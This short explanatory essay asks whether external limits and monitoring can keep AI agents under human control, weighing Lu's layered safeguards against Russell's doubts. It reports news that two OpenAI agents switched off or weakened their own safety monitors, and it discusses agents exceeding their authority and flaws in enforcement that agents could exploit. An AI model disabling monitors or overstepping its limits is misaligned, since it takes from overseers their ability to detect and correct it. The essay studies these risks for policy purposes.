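The argument for outside limits is that they work without the agent's cooperation. A payment system can refuse an expired key no matter how clever the agent is, and people can tighten the limits as they learn. Qinghua Lu, a member of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, takes roughly this position in the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. She wants developers to adapt existing safeguards and add new ones, for both the AI and the system around it, so that protection keeps up with agents' abilities. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop any that exceed their authority.

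The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that people can keep control indefinitely, and asks how they could retain power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. People write the software that enforces a limit, and it will have flaws. A more capable agent can find more of them, and its overseers may struggle to understand what it is doing. Monitoring systems are vulnerable too. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that in October two agents switched off or weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour, and that OpenAI couldn't yet explain why.

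Zhang and colleagues found that agents' skill is unrelated to whether they overstep limits stated in words. This seems to favour Lu, but it doesn't show whether more capable agents are better at defeating enforced limits. OpenAI's comparison of its long-running model with earlier ones is more relevant to that question, and it supports Russell. The strongest reply is that overseers can use AI too, as in Anthropic's auto mode. Whether the limits hold then depends partly on whether the overseeing systems improve as fast as the agents and whether they share the agents' faults.

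Whether a limit holds also depends on who controls it. An AI developer sets the budgets, permissions and end dates of its own models and often earns more by extending them, just as General Growth could replace the managers its lenders relied on. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and monitoring systems, and that California has sued the company over its loss of control of AI agents. The evaluators may find breaches that OpenAI missed, but OpenAI still seems to decide whether to stop a model.
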